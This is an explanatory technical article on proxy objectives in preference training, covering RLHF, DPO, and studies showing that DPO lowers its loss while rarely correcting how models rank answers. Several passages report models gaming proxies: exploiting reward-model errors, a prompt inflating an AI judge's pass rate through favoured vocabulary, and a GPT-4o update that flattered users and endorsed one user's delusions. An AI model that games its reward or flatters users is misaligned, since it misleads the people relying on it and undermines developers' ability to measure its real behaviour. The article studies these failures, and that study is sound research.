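# Proxy objectives in language-model training: when the measured objective improves and the intended behaviour does not

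## What is a proxy objective, and how can it fail?

A proxy objective is a measurable quantity that developers train a language model to improve, as a substitute for the behaviour they want. For example, they may want a chatbot to be helpful, but no formula computes whether an answer is helpful. They can instead compute whether the model gives a higher probability to the answer that a person preferred, or whether a program it wrote passes its tests. Training improves the measured quantity, but the intended behaviour doesn't always improve with it, and may stay the same or get worse.

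Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open language model, on pairs of answers in which a person had preferred one to the other. The loss, the number that training tries to reduce, kept falling. Yet when the loss on unseen pairs reached its lowest point, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the training pairs in which it had initially given the rejected answer the higher probability. Anyone watching only the loss would have thought the model was learning which answers people prefer.

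Developers use several substitutes for what people want when they train and test a chatbot. Nobody can write down people's wishes in full, and the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* starts from the fact that no universally good reward function for chatbots exists. Developers instead record which of two answers a person prefers, but not why. They use a loss function to turn these comparisons into a single number that training can lower. To check whether training worked, they compute a score on comparisons they held back. Members of the public may then ask questions unlike any in the recorded comparisons, and nobody has compared the answers they receive with any alternatives.

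Each of these steps can lose information. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the process as compression, in which different behaviours end up with the same score. A valid proof and a fabricated argument, for example, may score alike. Nathan Lambert, who has worked on open models such as Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, calls the accuracy of a learned scoring model "a proxy for a proxy", because the model imitates data that captures people's preferences incompletely.

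Goodhart's law states the general problem: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. The Reserve Bank of Australia traces the idea to a paper on British monetary policy that the economist Charles Goodhart gave in Sydney in July 1975. The law does not hold in every case. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives an exception: a score that is too high by the same amount for every answer still ranks the answers correctly, so training on it does no harm. Training can do harm when the score ranks worse answers above better ones and the training method is strong enough to make those worse answers common.

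### How a model assigns probability to an answer

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the tokens written so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. To produce an answer, the software draws one token, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t}\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

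Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $y_t$ its $t$-th token, and $y_{<t}$ the tokens before that one. The symbol $\pi$ stands for the model, which researchers call the policy when they treat it as a probability distribution over answers. If the three tokens of a short answer have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, the answer has probability $0.5 \times 0.4 \times 0.9 = 0.18$. With hundreds of tokens the product becomes tiny, so researchers add the logarithms of the probabilities instead.

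Extra tokens can only lower an answer's total probability, so a long, good answer is often less probable than a short, poor one. Chen and colleagues note that the preferred answer in a pair is usually the longer one, which lowers its probability for reasons unrelated to quality.

Developers first train the network to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. The resulting model continues text well but is unreliable at answering questions. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) shows a model at this stage completing a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model correctly names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona.

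Supervised fine-tuning is the usual remedy. Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to assign each answer a higher log-probability, token by token. Because this method only trains the model to imitate good answers, it provides no information about how they compare with worse ones.

### Preference pairs and reward models

People often find it easier to judge two answers than to write an excellent one, so training can use preference pairs. Each consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ (the winner) and a rejected answer $y_l$ (the loser). In one of Lambert's examples, the prompt asks for an explanation of the moon landing for a six-year-old. One answer describes the Apollo program culminating in a successful lunar landing. The other explains that people built a special rocket and two astronauts walked around and came home. Most readers can choose between them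 at once, though few could write a formula for the choice. An AI model now often makes the choice instead of a person.

Chen and colleagues point out that, as of 2024, most preference datasets kept either one rater's choice or only the combined verdict of several. In a combined verdict, a narrow majority looks the same as a unanimous vote.

To learn from such pairs, researchers need an assumption about how choices come about. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, from a 1952 statistics paper. It supposes that every answer has a hidden score $r$ and that the chance of preferring one answer to another depends on the difference between their scores:

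$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts the difference $z$ between two answers' scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two gives 88%. Adding ten points to the score of every answer for a prompt changes none of these predictions, so the data can determine only the differences between those scores.

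The assumption is convenient but somewhat crude. If half the raters want brevity and half want detail, Bradley–Terry can fit their votes only by giving the short and long answers the same score, as if everyone were indifferent.

A reward model relies on this assumption. Developers take a fine-tuned language model, add a layer that outputs a single number $r_\phi(x,y)$, and train the model to minimise $-\log\sigma(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l))$. This loss is small when the preferred answer $y_w$ scores clearly higher than the rejected answer $y_l$. The trained reward model can then score answers that no person has read.

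### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. The full objective also contains a penalty for moving too far:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

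The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before preference training, usually straight after supervised fine-tuning. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from the reference model's. It is the average of $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over answers sampled from the current policy. If the reference model splits its probability evenly between two answers and the trained policy splits it 80 to 20, the divergence is about 0.19. If nothing has changed, it is zero. The constant $\beta$ sets the penalty per unit of divergence.

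The penalty is used because a reward model learns from a limited set of answers. As the policy changes, it writes answers unlike any in that set, and the reward model may score poor ones highly. The penalty also discourages the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) observe in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that the penalty alone has not been enough to prevent policies from exploiting the reward model's errors.

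### The DPO loss

RLHF requires a reward model and a training loop that keeps generating text. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without both. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, rests on the fact that the RLHF objective has an exact solution for any reward $r$:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

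In words: take the reference model's probability for each answer, multiply it by a factor that grows with the reward, and divide by $Z(x)$ so that everything sums to one. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, because it is a sum over all possible answers. But the equation also works backwards. Solved for the reward, it gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

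Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The $Z(x)$ term is identical in both, so it cancels. What remains is a formula for people's preferences that contains the policy and the reference model and no separate reward. Training then looks for the policy under which the recorded choices are most probable. Write $\Delta_\theta(y)$ for the change in an answer's log-probability since training began:

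$$\Delta_\theta(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

The DPO loss, which training minimises, is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\Delta_\theta(y_w)-\beta\,\Delta_\theta(y_l)\Big)\Big]$$

The two terms inside the large brackets are implicit rewards, each a change in log-probability multiplied by $\beta$. The difference between them is the margin. The function $\sigma$ converts the margin into a predicted chance that a person prefers $y_w$, the negative logarithm penalises low values of this chance, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$. Each training step raises the probability of $y_w$ relative to that of $y_l$, and gives the most weight to pairs where $y_l$ has the higher implicit reward.

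Before the first training step, the policy equals the reference model, so the margin is zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69, on every pair, no matter how well or badly the model ranks it. Because the loss measures change since the start of training, two success rates need to be distinguished. Reward accuracy is the share of pairs in which $y_w$ has gained more probability than $y_l$ relative to the reference model. Ranking accuracy is the share in which the model gives $y_w$ at least as high a probability as $y_l$.

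DPO dominated open-model training in 2024. In *Lecture 6*, Lambert lists Olmo 3, SmolLM 3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3, all from 2025, among the models whose developers still used it or a close relative, but thinks it can produce a solid model rather than the best one. Developers have shifted effort towards tasks where software can check the result, such as mathematics with known answers or code with tests. Lambert describes such a checker as supplying an exact reward, with no proxy objective. Wang and colleagues disagree, because a checker that looks only at the final answer gives full reward to a lucky guess with invented reasoning. Lambert's description fits when only the final answer matters, but Wang and colleagues are more convincing about most software, because the tests cover only part of what the program has to do.

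### Four ways a proxy can fail

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of artificial agents, summarises a well-known classification of Goodhart effects by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. It lists four mechanisms that explain why a measure and a goal diverge: regressional (the measure correlates imperfectly with the goal), extremal (optimisation leaves the range where the correlation held), causal and adversarial. For anyone following a model through training, it is more practical to ask where the two diverge, so the rest of this discussion names four places where this can happen.

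A *wrong target* is a proxy that rewards something other than the intended behaviour, so that successful training produces the wrong result. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical example in which a reward model learns to treat length as a sign of quality, because informative answers tend to be long, and the policy learns to write longer answers that are no better. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 is probably a real example. The company withdrew it after three days because the model endorsed nearly anything users told it, including one user's belief that they were both a god and a prophet. Lambert recounts in *Lecture 9* that the training run had looked good on OpenAI's metrics. No pre-release evaluation tracked flattery.

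With a *missed target*, the lowest possible loss would produce the desired result, but training stops well above that loss. For example, the reference model might give the rejected answer sixteen times the probability of the preferred one, and training might reduce this ratio to four. The loss has fallen and the pair counts as a success under reward accuracy, but the model still gives the rejected answer a higher probability. The Pythia run described at the start is a missed target.

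A *loose target* is a loss that several outcomes satisfy equally well, some of them bad. DPO's loss depends only on the margin between the preferred answer $y_w$ and the rejected answer $y_l$. Training can raise the log-probability of $y_w by one and leave that of $y_l$ unchanged, or lower them by two and three respectively, and the loss is the same. In the second case, both answers have lost probability, which must have gone to other answers that perhaps no rater saw. When the preferred answer's probability falls along with the loss, researchers call it *likelihood displacement*. Lambert shows this in a DPO run on Olmo 1B, where the margin widened as the preferred answers' log-probability drifted down.

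An *off-policy score* is computed from answers that the model did not write. Ranking accuracy and reward accuracy are off-policy when the pairs come from a fixed dataset, because they then measure how well the model judges text by other people or models. Users read what the model itself writes, and a model could sort good essays from bad ones perfectly and still write badly.

The on-policy counterpart is the win rate, which is how often a judge prefers the model's own answers to a comparison model's answers or to some other fixed set. In the 2024 study, Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts and had GPT-4 judge the summaries. For DPO, they found little or no correlation between reward accuracy and win rate, and the loss predicted win rate no better. IPO, a variant method, showed a weak positive correlation, but it disappeared when they compared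 models of the same size, because the larger models did better on both measures.

### Checkpoints and withheld measures

Any of these failures, or more than one, could explain a disappointing finished model. To tell them apart, researchers save copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, and compute several metrics for each. A falling loss with flat ranking accuracy suggests a missed target. A widening margin with falling log-probabilities for the preferred answers suggests a loose target. If ranking accuracy rises while the win rate falls, the off-policy score no longer reflects what the model writes.

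A wrong target is harder to detect, because every quantity derived from the proxy may look excellent. Detecting it requires a withheld measure, which tracks the intended behaviour more closely and which researchers record during training but never train on. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* uses a fixed "gold-standard" reward model for this purpose. This model stands in for human raters and supplies the labels for a second reward model, the proxy. Only the proxy's scores guide the optimisation. Researchers can then plot both scores against the amount of optimisation.

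Wahi writes the warning sign as a pair of inequalities. Let $\hat J$ be the policy's average proxy reward and $J$ its average reward on the real task. Overoptimisation is under way between checkpoints $t$ and $t+1$ if

$$\hat J(\pi_{t+1})>\hat J(\pi_t)\quad\text{and}\quad J(\pi_{t+1})<J(\pi_t).$$

The test misses milder cases, in which the proxy improves but the real quality stays the same. Wahi reports one from a production system that tuned the model's prompt but not its weights. A revised prompt raised an AI judge's pass rate for the system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting vocabulary that the judge rewarded. The system's precision at finding defects, its actual task, did not change.

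Nobody can observe $J$ directly outside artificial set-ups. Researchers approximate it with expert review, independent tests or another model's ratings, and Wahi asks them to state what their chosen measure actually covers. The same request applies to win rates. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge, as did Rafailov and colleagues, because human judging is expensive and varies with the pool of raters. But AI judges have their own biases, and a model that drifted towards those biases during training would appear to be improving.

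## Do models trained on preference rankings learn to rank?

Researchers generally assumed that a model trained with DPO would give the better answer in a pair the higher probability. In 2024 Chen and colleagues tested this on more than a dozen open language models. Four had gone through preference training: the DPO versions of Zephyr 7B and Tulu 2 7B, and the chat versions of Google's Gemma 7B and Meta's Llama 2 7B. Most of the others were the kind of model that preference training starts from.

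The researchers computed the probability the model gives to each of the two recorded answers in a pair, and used these probabilities to calculate its ranking accuracy. The model didn't have to write anything. Random guessing would score 50%.

The researchers sampled 1,000 examples from each of six datasets. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chose between two chatbot answers. The labels in Stanford Human Preferences come from upvotes on Reddit, and those in UltraFeedback come from GPT-4. The validation set of AlpacaFarm, a research toolkit, is especially useful because four people voted on each pair.

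Preference-trained models scored below 60% on nearly all of these datasets. The researchers calculated each score in two ways, because total probability penalises long answers. Suppose a 100-token answer has a log-probability of −150 and a 40-token answer has one of −80. The short answer is far more probable in total. Per token, however, the long answer averages −1.5 and the short one −2, so the long answer wins. Length-normalised ranking accuracy uses these averages. The results on AlpacaFarm, leaving out pairs on which the voters tied, were:

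| Model | Ranking accuracy, length-normalised | Ranking accuracy, raw |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 54% | 42% |
| Tulu 2 DPO 7B | 53% | 42% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 54% | 40% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 53% | 40% |

The exception was the Synthetic Instruct GPT-J Pairwise dataset, on which Zephyr scored 95.1% after length normalisation. But Zephyr had already scored 94.3% there before DPO, so preference training accounts for little of that score.

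DPO changed both models but hardly changed how they ranked the answers in these datasets. On AlpacaFarm, Zephyr's length-normalised accuracy was 54.5% before DPO and 54.3% after it, while Tulu 2's went from 53.2% to 53.4%. On the HH-RLHF test set, Zephyr gained 1.4 points and Tulu 2 lost 0.4. With 1,000 pairs, sampling error can move a score near 50% by about three points in either direction.

### Ranking accuracy and reward accuracy

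Most of the published scores that show DPO models judging answers fairly well are reward accuracies. These measure how each answer's probability has changed since training began, so they don't necessarily conflict with the results above.

Suppose the reference model gives the preferred answer a log-probability of −60 and the rejected answer −50, and training changes these to −57 and −52. The pair is now correct by reward accuracy, because the preferred answer has gained log-probability relative to the rejected one, but incorrect by ranking accuracy, because the rejected answer is still about 150 times more probable. Conversely, if training moves a preferred answer from −50 to −53 and a rejected one from −60 to −59, the model still ranks the pair correctly, but the pair is incorrect by reward accuracy.

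*RM-Bench* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, provides a direct comparison. It includes four DPO models, all of which started from Tulu 2 13B and learned from different preference datasets. The researchers scored the same pairs with and without the reference model's probabilities:

| Preference data used for DPO | With reference model (reward accuracy) | Without it (ranking accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
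| HH-RLHF | 62.1% | 54.4% |
| StackExchange | 59.9% | 53.6% |
| Nectar | 58.8% | 44.6% |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 57.5% | 47.8% |

All four models did better than guessing on reward accuracy, and two did worse than guessing on ranking accuracy. Those two had learned something about which answers people prefer, but this was visible only when each was compared with its version before training.

Scores from separate benchmarks are harder to compare. *RewardBench* (2024) reports an overall reward accuracy of 71.7% for Tulu 2 DPO 7B, far above the 42% and 53% in the AlpacaFarm table. Part of the gap comes from the choice of pairs. The same model's reward accuracy was only 47.7% on the section of the benchmark that reuses older test sets, including HH-RLHF and Stanford Human Preferences. Low ranking accuracy on those two datasets may therefore be partly due to the datasets.

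Chen and colleagues consider ranking accuracy the more practical measure because a chatbot generates its answers from the trained model's probabilities, not from the ratio of those probabilities to the reference model's. That is a fair reason to care about ranking accuracy, even though the DPO loss doesn't reward it directly.

### What perfect training would achieve

Even a model that reached the exact optimum of its training objective would misrank some pairs, because both RLHF and DPO keep it close to the reference model. Chen and colleagues derived the ranking accuracy of such a model.

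The derivation starts from the exact solution of the RLHF objective, on which DPO also rests. Dividing the optimal policy's probability for one answer by its probability for the other removes the term $Z(x)$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\;e^{\,(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))/\beta}$$

Let $\alpha$ be the share of raters who prefer $y_w$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, $\alpha=\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, and rearranging this gives $e^{\,r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)}=\alpha/(1-\alpha)$. The rewards then drop out of the equation:

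$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

DPO has the same optimum if it is trained on the true share of raters who prefer each response. Its loss is then lowest when the predicted chance of preferring $y_w$ equals $\alpha$, which leads to the same equation.

The first factor on the right is the ratio of the probabilities that the reference model assigns to the two responses, and the second reflects the raters' preference between them. A smaller $\beta$ gives the raters' preference more weight. The optimal policy ranks the pair correctly if the product of the two factors is greater than one. Idealised ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in a dataset that the optimal policy ranks correctly.

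For example, suppose $\beta=0.1$ and the reference ratio for a pair is $e^{-20}$, so the reference model assigns a much higher probability to the rejected answer. Such a ratio isn't unusual, since twenty extra tokens in the preferred answer, each with a log-probability of −1, are enough to produce it.

If 80% of raters prefer $y_w$, the odds $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ are 4, and their tenth power is about a million, or $e^{13.9}$. The product is $e^{-6.1}$, so even the perfectly trained model assigns the preferred answer a probability about 460 times lower than the rejected one. If 90% of raters prefer it, the odds are 9, and their tenth power is about 3.5 billion, or $e^{22.0}$. The preferred answer is then about seven times more probable than the rejected one. The two answers are equally probable when roughly 88% of raters prefer $y_w$.

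The same condition can be written as a limit on $\beta$. If $c$ is the logarithm of the reference model's preference for the wrong answer, here 20, perfect training corrects the ranking when

$$\beta\le\frac{1}{c}\,\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

For this pair, the limit is about 0.07 with 80% agreement and 0.11 with 90%. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2026) proves a similar condition for rankings of more than two answers, where a single $\beta$ must be small enough for the most difficult neighbouring pair in the whole dataset.

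### The gap between observed and idealised accuracy

To apply the formula to real models, Chen and colleagues needed the share of raters behind each preference, which most datasets don't record. They used AlpacaFarm, which has four votes per pair. A unanimous vote would make the formula divide by zero, so they set the losing answer's share to 0.001. They also tried five values of $\beta$ between 0.01 and 10, because they didn't know the value used for some of the models. The table gives the median idealised accuracy, with the lowest and highest values in brackets, and how many points the observed accuracy falls below the median.

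| Model | Idealised, length-normalised | Gap | Idealised, raw | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 98% (86–100) | 44 | 99% (90–100) | 57 |
| Tulu 2 DPO 7B | 97% (87–100) | 44 | 99% (91–100) | 57 |
| Gemma 7B IT | 73% (73–97) | 19 | 93% (67–100) | 53 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 97% (87–100) | 44 | 99% (91–100) | 59 |

The gaps range from 19 to 59 points. On these figures, the reference model's influence explains only a small part of the low ranking accuracy, and most of the shortfall arises because training in practice stops far from the optimum.

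The idealised figures are less reliable than the observed ones, though. Raising $\beta$ can only make the optimum's ranking worse, so the median figure comes from the middle value tried, $\beta=1$. At that value, a three-to-one vote multiplies the reference ratio by 3 and a unanimous vote multiplies it by about 1,000. Zephyr's reference model ranked only 41.5% of the pairs correctly by raw probability. For the optimum to reach 99%, these multipliers would have to be large enough to correct almost all the pairs it ranked wrongly, yet the raw probabilities of long answers often differ by much more than a factor of 1,000. The length-normalised column is also less reliable because the formula describes total probabilities, and the derivation doesn't extend it to averages per token.

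There is probably still a large gap between the rankings that perfect training would produce and those that DPO produces, though its exact size is much less certain. Chen and colleagues trained their own Llama 2 model with $\beta=0.1$, and Haldar and colleagues used the same value. At that setting, a three-to-one vote can overcome a reference ratio as low as $e^{-11}$, and a unanimous vote can overcome a ratio as low as $e^{-69}$. Perfect training would therefore correct many pairs, but DPO left the rankings of Zephyr and Tulu 2 almost unchanged.

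### Answer length, raters and training data

The most obvious objection to the raw scores is that they penalise longer answers, which can by itself push a model below 50% when the preferred answers are longer. Length normalisation removes most of this penalty, but the four models still score only 53% or 54% on AlpacaFarm, so length can't explain the whole result. The normalised score also describes a distribution that users never encounter, because, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, there is no clear way to generate text from length-normalised probabilities.

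Unreliable labels could also lower the scores. HH-RLHF records one rater's choice per pair, and that rater may disagree with most people. If 75% of people prefer the better answer in every pair, a model that always ranks that answer higher will match a randomly chosen rater only 75% of the time. But this kind of noise doesn't bring a good ranker down to 50%, and the models also did poorly on AlpacaFarm, where each label combines four votes.

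A third possibility is that the models never trained on comparable data. The developers of several of them did not document their training sets, and a model can't reasonably be expected to reproduce preferences it has never seen. But *RewardBench* records that the Zephyr models finished their training with DPO on UltraFeedback, and Chen and colleagues tested Zephyr on this dataset. They checked whether its probabilities put all four answers to a prompt in the right order. Guessing would be right 4.2% of the time (one in 24). Zephyr was right 3.5% of the time with length normalisation and 1.8% without. The test is demanding, because one misplaced answer makes the whole order wrong and DPO had used only pairs of answers, but a model that had learned the preferences well should still have beaten guessing.

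The researchers' own training runs are more direct evidence against the objection. They trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, three times each from different random seeds, and measured the rankings on the same training data. In all three models, as already described for Pythia, DPO rarely reversed an incorrect ranking. The remaining weakness is that all nine runs used a single dataset.

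### Newer and larger models

The models in the 2024 study had at most about seven billion parameters, and all are now old. Later measurements of somewhat newer models show more mixed results.

In *AMaPO*, Deng, Feng and Lei (2025) applied DPO to versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They report ranking accuracies of 65% to 82% on held-out UltraFeedback pairs similar to the training data, well above any that Chen and colleagues found on human-labelled data. The same models scored only 53% to 56% on RM-Bench.

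These numbers may not measure the same thing as the 2024 ones. Deng and colleagues define ranking accuracy by raw probabilities, which favour short answers. RM-Bench has "easy" pairs, in which the better answer is more detailed or more heavily formatted, and "hard" pairs, in which the worse answer has that advantage. Scoring by raw probabilities should therefore give low accuracy on the easy pairs, but the DPO models got about 90% of them right and between 13% and 19% of the hard ones. This suggests that the scores were length-normalised or relative to the reference model. The paper's results tables also omit the models' accuracy before DPO, so it is unclear how much of the 65% to 82% came from preference training.

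Haldar and colleagues do report scores from before and after training. They collected five answers to each prompt from models of different strengths, ranked them with a separate reward model, and kept only prompts on which the reward model saw a clear difference between neighbouring answers. They then trained base models from 2024 with a version of DPO that learns from the whole ranking at once. Length-normalised ranking accuracy over all pairs changed as follows:

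| Model | Before training | After ranked DPO | After the paper's best new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 48.6% | 52.2% | 56.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.9% | 68.5% | 70.0% |

The larger model ranked far better than the smaller one even before preference training. Ranked DPO then added 3.6 points to the smaller model's score and 0.6 to the larger one's. Language models can therefore score higher than they did in 2024, but DPO still adds little to ranking on newer models and with cleaner labels.

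Four of the five answers to each prompt came from Qwen2.5 models, and the weakest usually came from the 1.5B version. A model may give high probability to text that resembles its own, whatever the quality. This would help the 7B model and hurt the 1.5B one, so some of the 19-point difference between them may come from this effect rather than from size.

No published measurement of ranking accuracy appears to cover a model released in 2025 or 2026. The closest recent result is from *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of diverse preferences, which tested the DPO version of Tulu 3 8B, a model from 2024. The model chose the preferred answer in 55.4% of pairs, compared with 70.0% for a dedicated reward model of the same size. But this is a reward accuracy, which doesn't measure how the model's own probabilities rank the answers. Researchers could measure that for Olmo 3 or SmolLM 3, whose weights are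 public. They can't for most closed models, because the test requires the model's probability for a text that someone else wrote, and the companies generally don't provide it.

### Does low ranking accuracy mean a bad model?

Chen and colleagues used ranking accuracy to examine what preference training does, partly because several training methods had been designed to improve it. They state that they do not propose it as a measure of quality. Their title, *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, is easy to misread as a claim that preference training doesn't work.

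DPO can improve the answers a model writes without making it good at scoring answers it did not write. In later tests by Deng and colleagues, DPO raised the win rate of a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B from 6.2% to 18.2%, after a correction for answer length, on a benchmark where an AI judge compares answers. The same DPO model scored 54.6% on RM-Bench, which tests how well a model scores answers written by others. That is close to guessing.

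Poor ranking is a more direct problem when developers use a model's probabilities to choose between answers. The RM-Bench comparison suggests that they can partly fix this by keeping the reference model and subtracting its log-probabilities from the trained model's before choosing. For the model trained on Nectar, this raised accuracy from 44.6% to 58.8% without further training.

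## Why can the loss fall while the ranking stays wrong?

The DPO loss depends on how a model has changed since training began, so the loss on a pair can fall a long way before the model ranks that pair correctly. An average over thousands of pairs doesn't show how often this happens. Chen and colleagues measured this by sorting training pairs into groups and following each group through training.

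### Four groups of training pairs

Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Pythia on HH-RLHF for five epochs, but Llama 2 for only one, to limit compute. They drew 1,000 training pairs at random and repeatedly sorted them during training by whether the reference model had ranked each pair correctly and whether the current model did.

For two of the resulting groups, the definitions determine whether the loss is above or below its starting value of 0.693. If the reference model ranked a pair correctly and the current model doesn't, the preferred answer's probability has fallen relative to the rejected one's, so the loss is above 0.693. If a wrong ranking has become correct, the loss is below 0.693. For the other two groups, the loss could be above or below 0.693.

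| Reference model's ranking | Current model's ranking | Loss on these pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | Free to rise or fall; it fell |
| Correct | Wrong | Necessarily above 0.693 |
| Wrong | Correct | Necessarily below 0.693 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Free to rise or fall; it fell |

Surprisingly, the last row shows that the loss fell and the margin grew throughout training on pairs that the model kept ranking wrongly, much as they did on pairs it had ranked correctly from the start.

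As noted earlier, training corrected fewer than 10% of Pythia's initially wrong pairs. That figure was measured when the validation loss (the loss on held-out pairs) was lowest, which for most GPT-2 and Pythia runs was at the end of the first pass through the data. Developers would normally stop there, because further training improves the fit to the training pairs but worsens it on new ones. Ranking accuracy eventually rose substantially, but only long after that point.

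The corrections add little to ranking accuracy. The public version of Pythia 2.8B ranks 46.6% of HH-RLHF training pairs correctly by raw probability, and Chen and colleagues found that fine-tuning on preferred answers doesn't raise such scores much. If about half the pairs start out wrong, correcting a tenth of the wrong ones adds roughly five percentage points, minus whatever the model loses on pairs it used to rank correctly.

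### The loss threshold

For any single pair, it is possible to calculate how low the loss must go before the ranking becomes correct. Let $c$ again measure how strongly the reference model favours the rejected answer, and let $s$ measure how strongly the current model favours the preferred one:

$$c=\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x),\qquad s=\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$$

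With these symbols, the DPO loss on the pair is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta(s+c)\big).$$

The ranking is correct exactly when $s\ge 0$, which is the same as $\beta(s+c)\ge\beta c$. Since $-\log\sigma(z)$ falls as $z$ rises, this holds exactly when

$$\mathcal{L}\le-\log\sigma(\beta c).$$

That completes the proof. With $\beta=0.1$, the thresholds are:

| $c$ | Reference model's ranking | Loss at which the current ranking is correct |
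|---|---|---|
| −10 | Correct; preferred answer 22,000 times more probable | 1.313 or lower |
| 0 | Tie | 0.693 or lower |
| 10 | Wrong; rejected answer 22,000 times more probable | 0.313 or lower |
| 20 | Wrong; rejected answer 485 million times more probable | 0.127 or lower |
| 50 | Wrong; ratio of about $5\times10^{21}$ | 0.0067 or lower |

Suppose training on the pair with $c=10$ reduces the rejected answer's probability from 22,000 times that of the preferred answer to about 7 times, so that $s=-2$. The loss falls from 0.693 to 0.371, but the model still ranks the pair wrongly, because the ranking becomes correct only when the loss falls below 0.313. With $c=50$, the loss would have to fall to about a hundredth of its starting value before the ranking changed.

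The same arithmetic explains why average loss reveals so little about ranking accuracy. Suppose a dataset has two pairs, one with $c=10$ and one that the reference model already ranks correctly. If training raises $s$ by 8 on both pairs, the average loss is 0.371 and ranking accuracy stays at 50%. If it raises $s$ by 10.5 on the first pair and 5.9 on the second, the average loss is again 0.371, but ranking accuracy is 100%.

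In the trained models, most of the pairs ranked correctly at the lowest validation loss were ones the reference model had already ranked correctly. Chen and colleagues conclude that even mild errors in the reference model can make it virtually impossible for DPO to correct a ranking. This conclusion is stronger than the theorem, which only restates the ranking condition in units of loss and doesn't show how hard the threshold is to reach. The evidence that training rarely reaches the threshold comes from the experiment. Comparing thresholds across values of $\beta$ can also be misleading. With $\beta=0.01$ and $c=10$, for example, the threshold is 0.644, which looks easy to reach, but $s$ still has to rise by 10.

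Part of the reason may be how DPO weights pairs. It scales each pair's gradient in proportion to $\sigma(-\beta(s+c))$, which depends on the margin and not on whether the ranking is correct. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) points out that every pair starts with a margin of zero and a weight of one half. At first, then, DPO gives a badly misranked pair the same weight as a correctly ranked one. The weight then shrinks as the margin grows, even if the ranking is still wrong.

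Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, call this premature satisfaction. In their example, $\beta$ is 1 and training has moved $s$ from −3 to −1. The ranking is still wrong, but the weight has already dropped from 0.5 to 0.119. The effect is weaker at the more usual $\beta=0.1$, where a pair with $c=10$ still has a weight of 0.27 when its ranking becomes correct. For $c=50$ that weight would be 0.0067, so premature satisfaction is a good explanation for the most extreme pairs. Milder errors probably persist because the validation loss reaches its minimum before the probabilities have moved far enough.

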